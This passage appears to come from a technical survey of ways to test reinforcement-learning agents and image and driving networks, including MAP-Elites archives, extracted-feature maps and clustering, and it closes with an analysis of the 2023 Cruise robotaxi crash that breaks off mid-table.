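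The paper concludes that a well-chosen pair of axes can substantially increase the number of faults found, and that the other pairs were all competitive and did not hurt the search's ability to reveal diverse faults. The failure counts support this for MAP-Elites but not for Novelty Search, which did worse than random testing with a pair that the paper itself calls inappropriate.

A count of failures also doesn't show diversity, because a search can find 30% more failures that are all of one kind. The number of cells that hold a failure is a closer measure of diversity, and it was similar for the tools under all four pairs. The final states of the failed runs stayed within 11% of random testing. Quality-diversity search thus found more ways to make the walker fall, but there is no clear evidence that it found more kinds of fall.

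The larger problem is that experts designed all four pairs to capture how a walker moves. Mazouni and colleagues attribute MAP-Elites' steadiness to this, since every pair was meaningful enough to capture some diversity. The experiment compared only sensible axes with each other. It could not show what a tester loses when an important dimension is missing, because the researchers had no list of the walker's distinct faults and never removed an axis known to separate two of them.

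As with the joystick arm, re-indexing could have given a partial answer with little extra work. One could re-file the failures found with distance and tilt as the axes under another pair of axes. Any that landed in a cell where that pair's own search had found no failure would be failures that search had missed. The paper reports no such comparison.

Averages over a run may also record the direction of a fall poorly, because the fall takes up only the last part of the run and may barely change the average tilt. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) grouped the walker's crashes by the path of the robot's movements and examined samples from two groups. In one, the robot moved slowly, lost its support and fell forwards. In the other, it lost its posture and fell backwards.

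### Axes that need no expert

Members of the same group later tried axes that do not depend on the task. In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues built such axes from runs with randomness left in, and they report that quality-diversity search does not necessarily need domain knowledge.

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Betten, Mazouni and colleagues checked general axes against an outside measure. They collected difficult situations in small versions of four Atari games and had 15 trained agents play on from each one. One axis measured how much the agents' observations differed, and the other how sure the agents were of their next action. Each cell held the situation in which the most agents failed, provided at least one succeeded.

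For comparison, the researchers also took the 2,500 hardest situations without a grid. They then had 20 other agents play both collections and counted how many different game states the agents encountered per test.

| Game | Hardest 2,500 | With the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 |

The archive increased variety in three games but not in Breakout. Betten and colleagues suspect either that their axes describe diversity poorly there or that the hardest situations were already varied. Breakout is also the simplest of the four games, which may limit how much variety is possible. Looking at the filled cells of the Breakout archive would not have raised either suspicion.

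### An independent test of the walker

Kang and colleagues tested Mazouni's quality-diversity tool alongside random testing and four other tools. They gave each tool 12 hours instead of a fixed number of tests, and counted a crash only if a second, separately trained agent could complete the same course. To measure variety, they sorted the crashes into clusters, once by scenario and once by the robot's movements.

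Quality-diversity search crashed the walker in 5.6% of its tests, compared with 1.8% for random testing. But it ran far fewer tests in the time allowed, about 132,000 against 445,000, and found fewer crashes in total, 7,330 against 8,026. Its crashes fell into 16.4 movement clusters on average, against 15.8 for random testing, a difference well within the variation between trials. When variety was measured without the archive's own axes, quality-diversity search found little extra for the walker, which fits the similar figures for failing cells in the 2024 study.

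The researchers then retrained the walker on the crashes each tool had found. After retraining on the crashes from quality-diversity search, that tool found 41.5% fewer crashes, but random testing found 15% more and MDPFuzz 31% more. The increases may come from the retraining rather than from gaps in the archive, since retraining on crashes from some other tools had similar side effects. Either way, a developer who repeated only the original search would have seen a large improvement and missed the increases, so repairs need to be tested with other tools as well.

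Different tools also rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions. Kang and colleagues infer that a single tool leaves wide blind spots, but crashes from different starting conditions may share the same fault. The researchers trained a warning system on the crashes from quality-diversity search, and it classified runs from the other tools with at least 93.5% accuracy. The system used the last 25 steps before a crash, which may look alike whatever the cause, so its accuracy does not show that the tools found the same faults.

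### Spreading tests over the inputs

A tester could also spread the tests over the scenarios themselves instead of using behavioural axes. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose one such method, Prior Random Testing. It uses the tester's beliefs about which tasks are hard only to decide what to test first. It then spreads tests evenly, because an agent can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one.

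The method constructs each new test one input at a time.

1. For each input, find the value farthest from those in earlier tests.
2. Choose the input with the largest such distance, relative to its range, and set it close to that value.
3. Keep only the earlier tests that are similar to the new one on this input.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until all of them have values.

Suppose an input runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The value 1 comes next because it is 0.3 away from the nearest test. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 away, so it follows. The ends of a range are therefore tested early, which suits tasks that are hardest at the extremes.

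If the tester believes that the middle is harder, a simple formula moves the ends there. For an input t between 0 and 1 it is

$$F(t) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - t & \text{if } t \le 0.5 \\ 1.5 - t & \text{if } t > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A confidence setting, λ, determines how closely the method sticks to the chosen points. Within a gap from p to q, it draws a random number θ between 0 and 1 and shifts the new value away from the midpoint by

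$$|1 - 2\theta|^{\lambda} \cdot \frac{q - p}{2}$$

With λ = 1, every value in the gap is equally likely. Lin and colleagues used λ = 20, which usually keeps the value very close to the midpoint.

They tested four agents that failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests. One was the Lunar Lander agent, and the other three had to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), rock a weak car out of a valley (Mountain Car) and make a simulated human figure walk (Humanoid). The average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 trials, was as follows.

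| Task | Prior Random Testing | MAP-Elites | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 1,617 | 492 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 567 | 533 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 656 | 2,177 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,789 | 1,261 |

The difference between Prior Random Testing and MAP-Elites was statistically significant except in Humanoid, but the first failure is an awkward basis for judging quality-diversity search. For Lunar Lander, Lin and colleagues used the settings from Mazouni's published code. If those included the 1,000 random tests of the 2024 study, MAP-Elites would have found its first failure during those tests about 80% of the time, before the archive had begun to guide the search. That would explain why its result is so close to that of random testing.

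Lin and colleagues were slightly wrong about Mountain Car. They expected the hardest start to be near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5 with no speed, but the failures were closer to −0.3. MDPFuzz, which could follow falling rewards towards the failures, needed only 96 tests. The misplaced belief slowed Prior Random Testing but did not stop it from finding the failures, because its tests eventually spread out.

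Quality-diversity search found many failures once it had found one, because it then mutated that scenario repeatedly. But in the Cart Pole trial that Lin and colleagues plotted, it missed a group of failures in which the cart starts at the far left and almost at rest. They write that running more tests would be unlikely to reveal this group. This looks like a blind spot, but its cause is unclear. Every successful run in Cart Pole earns the same reward, so severity could not guide the search towards a first failure. The axes may also have been unsuitable. The researchers report only that they adapted the settings for this task from those for Taxi.

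To compare diversity, Lin and colleagues had each tool generate 10,000 tests and estimated the entropy of the inputs,

$$H = -\int p(x) \log p(x)\, dx$$

where p(x) is the density of tests at x. A higher H means that the tests are more spread out. In Cart Pole it was 0.45 for Prior Random Testing, 0.21 for random testing and −4.35 for MAP-Elites. Because H is a logarithm of volume, the tests from MAP-Elites occupied roughly 1/120 of the volume that those from Prior Random Testing did. In Lunar Lander the ratio was about 1 to 3.5.

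These figures compare the tools on the quantity that Prior Random Testing spreads out. MAP-Elites seeks variety in behaviour, and variety in inputs is no substitute for it. In the walker tests by Kang and colleagues, crashes found by SeqDivFuzz formed 8 clusters by scenario but only 2 by movement, while those found by quality-diversity search formed 2 by scenario and 16.4 by movement. A fairer comparison would score Prior Random Testing and MAP-Elites on something neither optimises, such as the final states of failed runs.

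Prior Random Testing avoids collapse because it has no cells. If the simulation has no randomness, the inputs also determine everything in a run, including which fault causes a failure. Dense enough tests would reach every fault that the chosen inputs can trigger, even one that nobody suspected.

Lin and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained agents with several algorithms and saw large blocks of failures where they had expected hard tasks. They also saw isolated failures elsewhere, which only the evenly spread tests revealed. They mapped the failures using Prior Random Testing itself, with up to 100,000 tests per agent, so the maps omit any failures that fell between the tests.

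Dense testing becomes impractical as inputs are added. Spreading 10,000 tests evenly gives 100 values per input when there are two inputs, but only 10 when there are four. Humanoid has 47 inputs, and trying just two values of each in every combination would take about 140 trillion tests. The tester must also decide what counts as an input. In Lunar Lander, Lin and colleagues varied only the initial force, as Mazouni and colleagues had done, so neither method would find a fault that appears only on different terrain. Spreading tests over inputs moves the blind spot from the descriptors to the list of inputs, where it is easier to notice because a tester can compare that list with everything the simulator allows them to change.

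## Expert-chosen and extracted features in lane keeping and image recognition

Comparing a list of inputs with everything a tester could change is harder when the input is an image. A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, far too many to spread tests over evenly, and almost every combination of pixel values looks like noise. Testers of image classifiers therefore need another way to describe how two digits differ. One research group first had people choose the descriptors, called features, and later extracted them from neural networks.

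### How people chose the axes

In *DeepHyperion* (2021), Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues used MAP-Elites to test two networks. One reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images, and gets 99.8% of the test images right. The other steers a car in the driving simulator BeamNG, using pictures from an onboard camera. It has to keep the car in the right-hand lane of an empty two-lane road on a clear day, so the tests could not find faults that appear only in fog or traffic.

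For the digits, severity depends on the classifier's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in a wrong one. For the car, it depends on

$$m(x) = \min_t \left(\frac{w}{2} - d_t\right)$$

where w is the width of the lane and d_t is the distance between the car and the middle of the lane at time t. In both cases the search looks for low values, and a value below zero is a failure.

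To find axes, the researchers acted as their own experts. Three of them looked at digits and four at roads. They noted properties that seemed to matter and rated each example on a scale of about five levels. After a trial round with 30 digits and 40 roads, they met to settle disagreements, then rated another 600 digits and 400 roads. Finally, they looked for a formula for each property and checked whether its values correlated with their ratings. In the table, agreement is the share of trial examples on which two raters differed by at most one level.

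| Property | What the formula measures | Agreement | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness of a digit | Number of light pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Discontinuity of a digit | Total distance between consecutive pieces of the digit | 100% | 0.90 |
| Rotation of a digit | Slope of a line fitted through the digit | not measured | 0.43 |
| Smoothness of a digit | Average angle of its curves | 66% | 0.05 |
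| Smoothness of a road | Radius of the sharpest turn | 95.8% | 0.58 |
| Complexity of a road | Number of turns | 87.5% | 0.63 |
| Orientation of a road | Number of directions it covers | 89.5% | 0.66 |

The researchers dropped smoothness as a feature of digits because they disagreed about it and found no formula that matched their ratings. The sharpness of corners was therefore a dimension they knew about but did not measure.

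The raters also nearly left out rotation. None of them proposed it during the trial round, and it came up only in the meeting afterwards, so three other people might well have ended up with a different list. The formula for rotation also fits the ratings loosely, with a correlation of 0.43, and so accounts for about 18% of their variation.

For the car, the researchers added two descriptors of how it drove, taken from earlier work on driving quality. These are how much the steering angle varied and the mean lateral position, which is the car's average distance from the middle of the lane.

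### One car, several failure maps

Each map has two axes of up to 25 intervals. The researchers used the evaluation log as well as the elites, and calculated what share of all the runs in each cell failed. They called a cell failure-prone if this share was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65.

The failure-prone cells formed a clear region when the map's axes were lateral position and steering variation. The car tended to leave the lane when it drove close to the edge and its steering varied a lot. The cells also formed a clear region when the axes were lateral position and the radius of the sharpest turn, but not when they were the number of turns and the radius of the sharpest turn. Someone who had only this last map could easily conclude that the car's failures followed no pattern.

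Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that descriptors of behaviour may be more useful than descriptors of the road. There is a less interesting explanation for part of the difference. Lateral position is an average of the same distance d that decides whether a run fails, and a car that drives near the edge on average is likely to cross it at some point. An axis so close to the definition of failure will separate failures from successes on almost any system, but it says little about why the car drifted. (Each pair of axes also guided its own search, so the maps don't show the same runs.)

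The scale of an axis matters as well as the feature it measures. *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) presented DeepHyperion-CS, an improved version of DeepHyperion. It replaced the radius of the sharpest turn with its inverse, the curvature, because radius spread smooth roads, which seldom cause trouble, over a wide range of values.

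Suppose the radius runs from 10 to 110 metres. Dividing it into 25 equal intervals gives 15 intervals to roads whose sharpest turn has a radius above 50 metres, while 25 equal intervals of curvature give those roads about 3. Using curvature therefore provides finer detail where the researchers expected failures and coarser detail elsewhere. This is sensible for finding more failures, but the joystick arm's surprising failure occurred at the end of an axis that such a change would compress.

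DeepHyperion-CS also caps the severity of failures. Once a run is bad enough, a worse one in the same cell can't replace it. The cap is meant to avoid swapping a known failure for a more extreme one that happens under similar conditions. This treats two failures in one cell as a single discovery, which is right only if the axes capture the conditions that matter. The cap does help diversity, because a fault that is always slightly milder than another is no longer replaced in every cell.

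### Signs of something the axes did not measure

DeepHyperion-CS was meant to help developers extend their training data, and one test of whether it does so gives indirect evidence about unmeasured dimensions. The researchers placed the training examples in the same maps as the generated tests. They then counted the cells where the search had found a failure but which contained either no training examples or only ones that the network handled correctly.

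| System and axes | Newly failing cells, no training examples | Newly failing cells, only correct training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: discontinuity and boldness | 101.1 | 60.9 |
| Digits: rotation and boldness | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| Digits: rotation and discontinuity | 127.8 | 48.3 |
| Car: lateral position and steering variation | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Car: lateral position and number of turns | 11.2 | 9.5 |
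| Car: steering variation and curvature | 12.1 | 0.0 |

In the last column's cells, two digits have nearly the same boldness and rotation, for example, but the network reads one correctly and misreads the other. With rotation and boldness, half of the newly failing cells are of this kind. The cause could be a small difference within the cell, the network having already seen the training digit, or a property that nobody measured. Comparing the two digits side by side would be an easy way to look for missing axes.

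Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that DeepHyperion might miss failures that do not align with the selected features, and that the choice of features depends on what the raters know and on the examples they see.

As with the joystick arm, some gaps on the maps came from a weak search. The original DeepHyperion left a large part of the rotation axis unexplored, where DeepHyperion-CS later found many failures. The newer version differs mainly in how it picks elites to mutate. It gives each elite a score,

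$$CS(x) = \frac{\text{mutants of } x \text{ that entered the archive}}{\text{times the search selected } x}$$

and prefers elites with high scores. An elite that the search has selected twice, with one success, has a score of 0.5.

### What the other tools missed

The DeepHyperion papers report that earlier tools missed most of the failures on the maps. One of these tools, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar inputs where only one fails. Another, DLFuzz, alters the pixels of existing images. With rotation and boldness as the axes, DeepHyperion found failures in over 250 more cells than the better of the two. For the car, with lateral position and steering variation as the axes, it found failures in 53.4 cells on average, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus.

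These counts use DeepHyperion's own axes, which the other tools were not designed to cover. The comparison therefore shows that the other tools left most of these maps empty, but it cannot show what DeepHyperion missed.

DeepJanus also returns only a small selection of the inputs it generates. In the DeepHyperion-CS study, Zohdinasab and colleagues counted failing cells again using every input DeepJanus had tried. On two of the three car maps, its count was statistically indistinguishable from that of DeepHyperion-CS. DeepJanus had found those failures but not returned them, so they could have been recovered from a saved evaluation log. On the digit maps, DeepHyperion-CS still found clearly more failing cells.

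### Axes taken from a neural network

Choosing features by hand takes a lot of work, and Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella could not define measurable features for photographs at all. They therefore built DeepTheia, which computes its own axes, and described it in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search* (2026). Later work on robots does something similar with sensor data.

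1. Feed an image into a neural network and read off the numbers in one of its last layers. This list of numbers is the image's feature vector.
2. Do this for the training images of one class, such as all fives, and apply principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the feature vectors vary most, and then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation.
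3. Project every new image onto these two directions. Its two coordinates are its descriptors.
4. Divide each axis into 25 intervals, which gives 625 cells, and run MAP-Elites.

If v is a feature vector, the first direction is

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \mathrm{Var}(w \cdot v)$$

and the first coordinate of an image is w₁ · v. The feature vectors can come from the network under test or from another one. The researchers tried both, using VGG16, a widely used image-recognition network, as the outside source.

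DeepTheia was tested on handwritten fives and on images of pizzas and teddy bears from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Tests on driving are planned for future work, so there is no direct comparison with the lane-keeping maps.

They mutated each photograph with an image generator that produces variations of it, using a prompt such as "A photo of pizza". They assumed that the result still showed a pizza. Whenever it did not, the oracle would have counted a correct answer as a failure.

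### Cell impurity

The researchers judged the maps by whether inputs in the same cell had the same outcome. For a map with n filled cells, the average cell impurity is

$$ACI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - p_{i}^2 - q_{i}^2\right)$$

where p_i is the share of inputs in cell i that fail and q_i = 1 − p_i is the share that pass. Take a map with three filled cells. In the first all ten inputs fail, in the second eight fail and two pass, and in the third five fail and five pass. Their impurities are

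$$1 - 1^2 - 0^2 = 0, \qquad 1 - 0.8^2 - 0.2^2 = 0.32, \qquad 1 - 0.5^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.5$$

and the average is about 0.27. The lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 0.5.

Impurity doesn't detect collapse. If the ten failures in the first cell had four different causes, its impurity would still be 0. The measure is useful for telling whether a region of the map is dangerous, but a map can score perfectly even if every cell combines failures from several faults.

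For the fives, the researchers compared DeepTheia with the three pairs of expert features from DeepHyperion-CS. They mutated the digits in the same way for both tools and ran each tool ten times. The "weak network" in the last row is a digit classifier they deliberately trained badly.

| Source of the axes | Filled cells | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: discontinuity and boldness | 269.2 | 0.070 |
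| Experts: rotation and boldness | 288.6 | 0.031 |
| Experts: rotation and discontinuity | 279.2 | 0.083 |
| Strong network under test | 262.5 | 0.028 |
| VGG16 | 346.3 | 0.052 |
| Weak network | 357.1 | 0.169 |

The extracted axes did well, though less uniformly than Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest. The best expert pair came very close to the strong network's features. It also had lower impurity than VGG16, although they describe the two as comparable. Their summary reports an impurity below 0.04 and more than 200 filled cells, but VGG16 does not meet the impurity figure for digits, and none of the photograph maps meets the cell count.

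The weak network filled the most cells and had by far the worst impurity. The researchers conclude that coverage alone can't measure a map's quality, since poor features may scatter similar images across many cells. The conclusion is sound, but this result supports it less than it seems to, because the weak network must also have been the one under test.

This follows from the figures for the ordinary test images, where the weak network's map had 278 filled cells and an impurity of 0.196. The strong classifier gets 99.11% of the 10,000 test images right, so it makes about 89 errors. Even if each error fell in a different cell and gave it the maximum impurity of 0.5, the average impurity across the 278 cells would be only 0.16.

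The comparison therefore changed both the features and the number of errors, and errors alone raise impurity. If errors fall at random in well-filled cells, the expected impurity is about 0.21 for a classifier that is wrong 12% of the time, like the weak one, and 0.018 for one that is wrong 0.9% of the time. The weak network's high score may therefore be weak evidence about its features.

Cells with a single input also lower the average impurity, since their impurity is always 0. They made up about 40% of filled cells in the photograph maps. For teddy bears, with features taken from the tested network, leaving these cells out would raise the average impurity from 0.061 to about 0.10.

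### What people saw in the cells

A principal component can't be interpreted as directly as "boldness", so the researchers asked people whether the cells made sense. They collected 40 responses for digits and 40 for photographs from raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each response covered ten questions and an attention check.

Each question showed raters two groups of four images, one from a single cell and the other from cells at least nine steps apart. The raters chose the group whose images were more alike, or said there was no difference.

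| Images | Single cell more alike | Distant cells more alike | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 78.25% | 4.00% | 18.50% |
| Photographs | 78.25% | 8.75% | 13.00% |

(The row for digits adds up to 100.75%, so one of its figures must be slightly off.)

People clearly see a resemblance among images in the same cell. But the comparison was easy, because the images in the other group came from widely separated parts of the map. The study doesn't show whether people could tell a cell from its neighbour. It also included no images from the expert maps, so it can't show whether extracted axes produce more coherent cells than "rotation and boldness" would.

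The ratings provide even less evidence about causes, because raters judged whether images looked alike and nobody asked them why the classifier had failed. Four images of the digit 5 could look very similar even though the classifier failed on one because of a closed loop and on another because of a missing top stroke. One fault can also affect images that look quite different and lie far apart on the map. As with the joystick arm's replayed elites, somebody would have to examine individual failures to find their causes.

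The researchers also retrained the classifiers on half of the failures DeepTheia generated and tested them on the other half. For digits, accuracy on these failures rose from 0% to more than 99%. For pizzas, it reached 51% with the tested network's features and 63% with VGG16's, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from about 79% to 77%.

The repair for digits may not be as complete as the result suggests, because mutants of the same images probably ended up in both halves. A harder test would run the retrained classifier on failures that DeepHyperion-CS had found with expert axes. If it still misclassified many of them, the extracted axes had left something out.

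### Clusters in place of a grid

De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025) took a different approach to extraction with TopoMap, which sorts existing inputs into clusters of similar ones rather than generating tests. Like the highway tests by Humeniuk and colleagues, it keeps every failure, even when several share a cluster.

TopoMap first compresses each input to a shorter list of numbers and then groups the lists. Both steps can be done in many ways, so it tries several combinations of methods and trains a neural network to tell the resulting clusters apart. It scores each combination by the pair of clusters that the network confuses most, and keeps the combination whose worst pair is easiest to separate. For MNIST, this produced 90 clusters.

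De Vita and colleagues chose not to use features from the tested network. Those features would require access to the network's inner workings, and the map would depend on how well the network was trained as well as on the data. Without them, one TopoMap can be used to test many classifiers.

To find out whether the clusters were related to faults, the researchers used mutation testing, which involves planting faults on purpose and checking whether tests reveal them. They used a tool called DeepCrime to produce faulty versions of six systems by changing how they were trained, for example by corrupting labels or altering the learning rate. They trained each version 20 times and counted a fault as detected if the faulty and original versions differed significantly in performance.

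For each fault, they ranked the clusters by the share of inputs that the faulty version got wrong more often than the original. They then combined clusters, starting from the top, until they had enough to detect the fault, and checked how often a random selection of the same size would have detected it.

On average, about 9% of the test inputs were enough to detect the fault. Random selections of the same size detected it in about 65% of cases, compared with 100% for the clusters. The 100% was guaranteed because the researchers kept adding clusters until they detected the fault. The ranking also uses the information that a tester would be looking for. The experiment does show that the inputs affected by a fault are often close together on the map.

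The results depend on the data. For digits, 2.5% of the inputs were enough to detect a fault, while random selections of that size succeeded only 42% of the time. Another system, the most similar here to the lane-keeping car, predicts steering angles from pictures of urban roads. TopoMap divided these pictures into only nine clusters. Detecting a fault took 30% of the inputs on average, and random selections of that size did almost as well, succeeding 88% of the time.

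De Vita and colleagues also tested the clusters on faults that the full test set had not detected. On these faults, the clusters beat random selection by 61 percentage points according to the abstract and 74 according to the results section. A fault that affects few inputs can disappear in an average over thousands, so some of these detections are probably real.

But the procedure appears to use the same trained networks to pick the clusters and to test them. Searching for clusters where a faulty version happened to do worse will sometimes produce a "significant" difference even when the two versions are equally good. Comparing two sets of unaltered networks in the same way would show how often this happens.

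The same clusters tended to reveal many different faults. For digits, one cluster contributed to detecting 67% of the faults. Such a cluster is a good place to look for failures, but a failure there does little to identify the fault that caused it.

TopoMap's human study was harder than DeepTheia's. Participants saw 15 examples from each of two clusters, then assigned new images to one or the other. They were right 67% of the time for digits and 62% for small colour photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. The neural network scored 92% and 86% on the same pairs. For the photographs, the researchers suspect that people and networks relied on different features. Clusters that a network separates easily can therefore be hard for an engineer to interpret.

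### Does extraction remove the tester's bias?

The case for extracting features rests on a weakness of expert-chosen axes. Speth, Jasper and colleagues write in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (2025) that testers may overlook certain types of defect because their defect hypotheses, or guesses about what might go wrong, come from their own mental models.

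Their own method, developed at the Technical University of Munich, learns its descriptors from the training images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They used 16 numbers for German traffic signs. A search adjusts these numbers until the classifier mislabels the reconstructed sign, and a clustering algorithm then groups the failures into regions.

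To test the method, they planted a fault by mislabelling about 10% of the training images, choosing signs with bright surroundings, and trained a classifier on the altered set. Among the failures for one type of sign, a large cluster of 385 images lay 0.41 from the point that represented bright surroundings. In the unaltered classifier, no cluster was closer than 1.09. The image at the centre of the large cluster did have a bright background.

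So a method without a brightness axis found a fault related to brightness, but Speth and colleagues chose this fault partly because they knew that the autoencoder captured brightness. They state that the method can't generate failures that depend on features the autoencoder doesn't encode or that are missing from the training data. When they tried a more varied collection with 100 kinds of image, the reconstructions were too blurred to test a classifier. They recommend the method to supplement expert-driven testing.

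DeepTheia's principal components have a more specific limitation, which is that they keep whatever varies most. Suppose a feature vector records three independent properties of a digit: its size, with a variance of 9, its boldness, with a variance of 4, and the width of a small gap in the stroke, with a variance of 0.25. The two principal components are then size and boldness. Together they retain

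$$\frac{9 + 4}{9 + 4 + 0.25} \approx 98\%$$

of the variation. If every failure comes from the gap, the map has still lost the one property that matters. It would then scatter the failures over the grid according to size and boldness, or mix them with successes. High impurity would be a warning sign in the second case, though it wouldn't tell anyone to look for a gap.

In practice, two components may retain much less than 98%. TopoMap needed 86 numbers to describe the same kind of digit, though it started from pixels rather than a network's features. DeepTheia also computes its components from training images before the search begins. A property that hardly varies in those images therefore has almost no influence on the axes, even if it varies widely across many failures the search later produces.

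Features taken from the network under test can also omit whatever the network fails to register. For example, a classifier that doesn't register thin gaps might read some fives as sixes. It would produce the same feature vector for a five with a thin gap and an otherwise identical one whose gap has closed. Both would land in the same cell, so no axis built from these features could show that the classifier misses the gap.

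The map may still have very low impurity. A classifier computes its answer from the numbers in its last layers, so images with similar numbers there tend to get similar answers. Low impurity is therefore partly a result of the choice of features, much as it was for the car's lateral position. An outside network such as VGG16 avoids this circularity and might reveal the gap, but it was trained on photographs and may miss details that distinguish handwritten digits.

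People still make many of the decisions when axes are extracted. In DeepTheia they choose the network, the layer, the images for the principal components, the number of axes and the size of the cells. In TopoMap they choose which methods to compare and what counts as a good set of clusters. These choices aren't based on suspicions about particular hazards, so they are unlikely to repeat the blind spots of an expert's list. Extracted axes are therefore a useful second way to examine the same system.

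Extracted features are harder to check for omissions, though. Anyone who reads "boldness, discontinuity and rotation" can object that sharp corners are missing, as the DeepHyperion team knew. A reader would have to work out what two unnamed directions in a network's feature space measure before making the same kind of objection. One way to start is to correlate each extracted axis with every property people can name. A property that correlates with neither axis is a candidate for a separate search.

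## The 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash and the features used to sort driving tests

People can check a list of named features for omissions, but only against failures they can imagine. A real crash is a harder check because it can involve something they didn't imagine. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. No evidence ties the crash to a failure archive, but investigators reconstructed it in enough detail to work out where common driving-test features would have placed it in one.

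Most of the detail about the crash comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines from both reports and advises readers to assume that they present Cruise as favourably as possible.

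### Two impacts and a second movement

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's software was tracking both her and the Nissan. It checked whether either might enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they might collide with each other.

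The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) short of the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer away, from 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
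| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to move again |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian by braking no later than 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her first. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the robotaxi's last chance to brake.

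The car's response after the impact had a separate cause. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software chose its response to a collision from characteristics such as who was involved, which part of the car they touched and how severe the impact seemed. By the time of the impact, the software no longer identified the object as a person, but this didn't change its response because it treated everything other than a large object or vehicle as a vulnerable road user.

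The software misidentified where the pedestrian had touched the car. It locates an impact by looking up the object's position just before contact. The laser sensors it relied on could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so it recorded a side impact. If it had recorded a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. Instead, it directed the car to pull over in the outermost lane.

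The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the position as a valid place to stop, and the car drove on. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite misclassifying the impact. It stopped after 20 feet because the pedestrian's body slowed one wheel and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote operators connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

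### Whether anyone had foreseen it

Cruise had foreseen collisions with pedestrians in general, since its software had rules for responding to them. Neither investigation establishes whether anyone had tested what the car would do with a person underneath it. Both exclude Cruise's safety processes from their scope, and the public version of Exponent's report omits many passages to protect business information.

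Some remarks by Cruise staff suggest how a tester could have left the scenario out. Koopman recounts that they used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". These remarks came after the crash, so they are weak evidence of what Cruise had tested before it. Koopman advises that developers' sense of which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

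Ordinary driving could easily have missed the problem. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles with the old software. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by then. If such collisions occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in five million miles is

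$$1 - e^{-5/10} \approx 39\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - e^{-5/100} \approx 5\%$$

at the two ends of the estimate. Simulation is the obvious way to find something this rare. For its estimate, Cruise searched old driving data and ran extensive simulations of comparable situations, which took about three weeks. So it could study the car's behaviour after a collision in simulation once it knew what to look for. The filing does not mention earlier tests of this kind.

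### Filing the crash under common test features

Suppose a tester files simulated crashes by type of road user, impact speed and time to collision, the gap between car and obstacle divided by their closing speed. Measures like these are common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars, describes its tests of automatic braking for pedestrians in *Front crash prevention*. A car earns points for how much it slows down and, in one scenario, for warning the driver at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact.

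At 18.4 mph, the robotaxi was covering 27 feet per second when the woman landed in its lane. Treating her as stationary from then on, the time to collision was

$$\frac{21.5 \text{ feet}}{27.0 \text{ feet per second}} \approx 0.8 \text{ seconds}$$

In a hypothetical version of the crash, she lands at the same moment and in the same place, but with more of her body in view of the laser sensors. The car brakes just as late and hits her at the same speed, but the software correctly records a frontal impact and makes an emergency stop.

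| Feature | Crash with pull-over | Crash with emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
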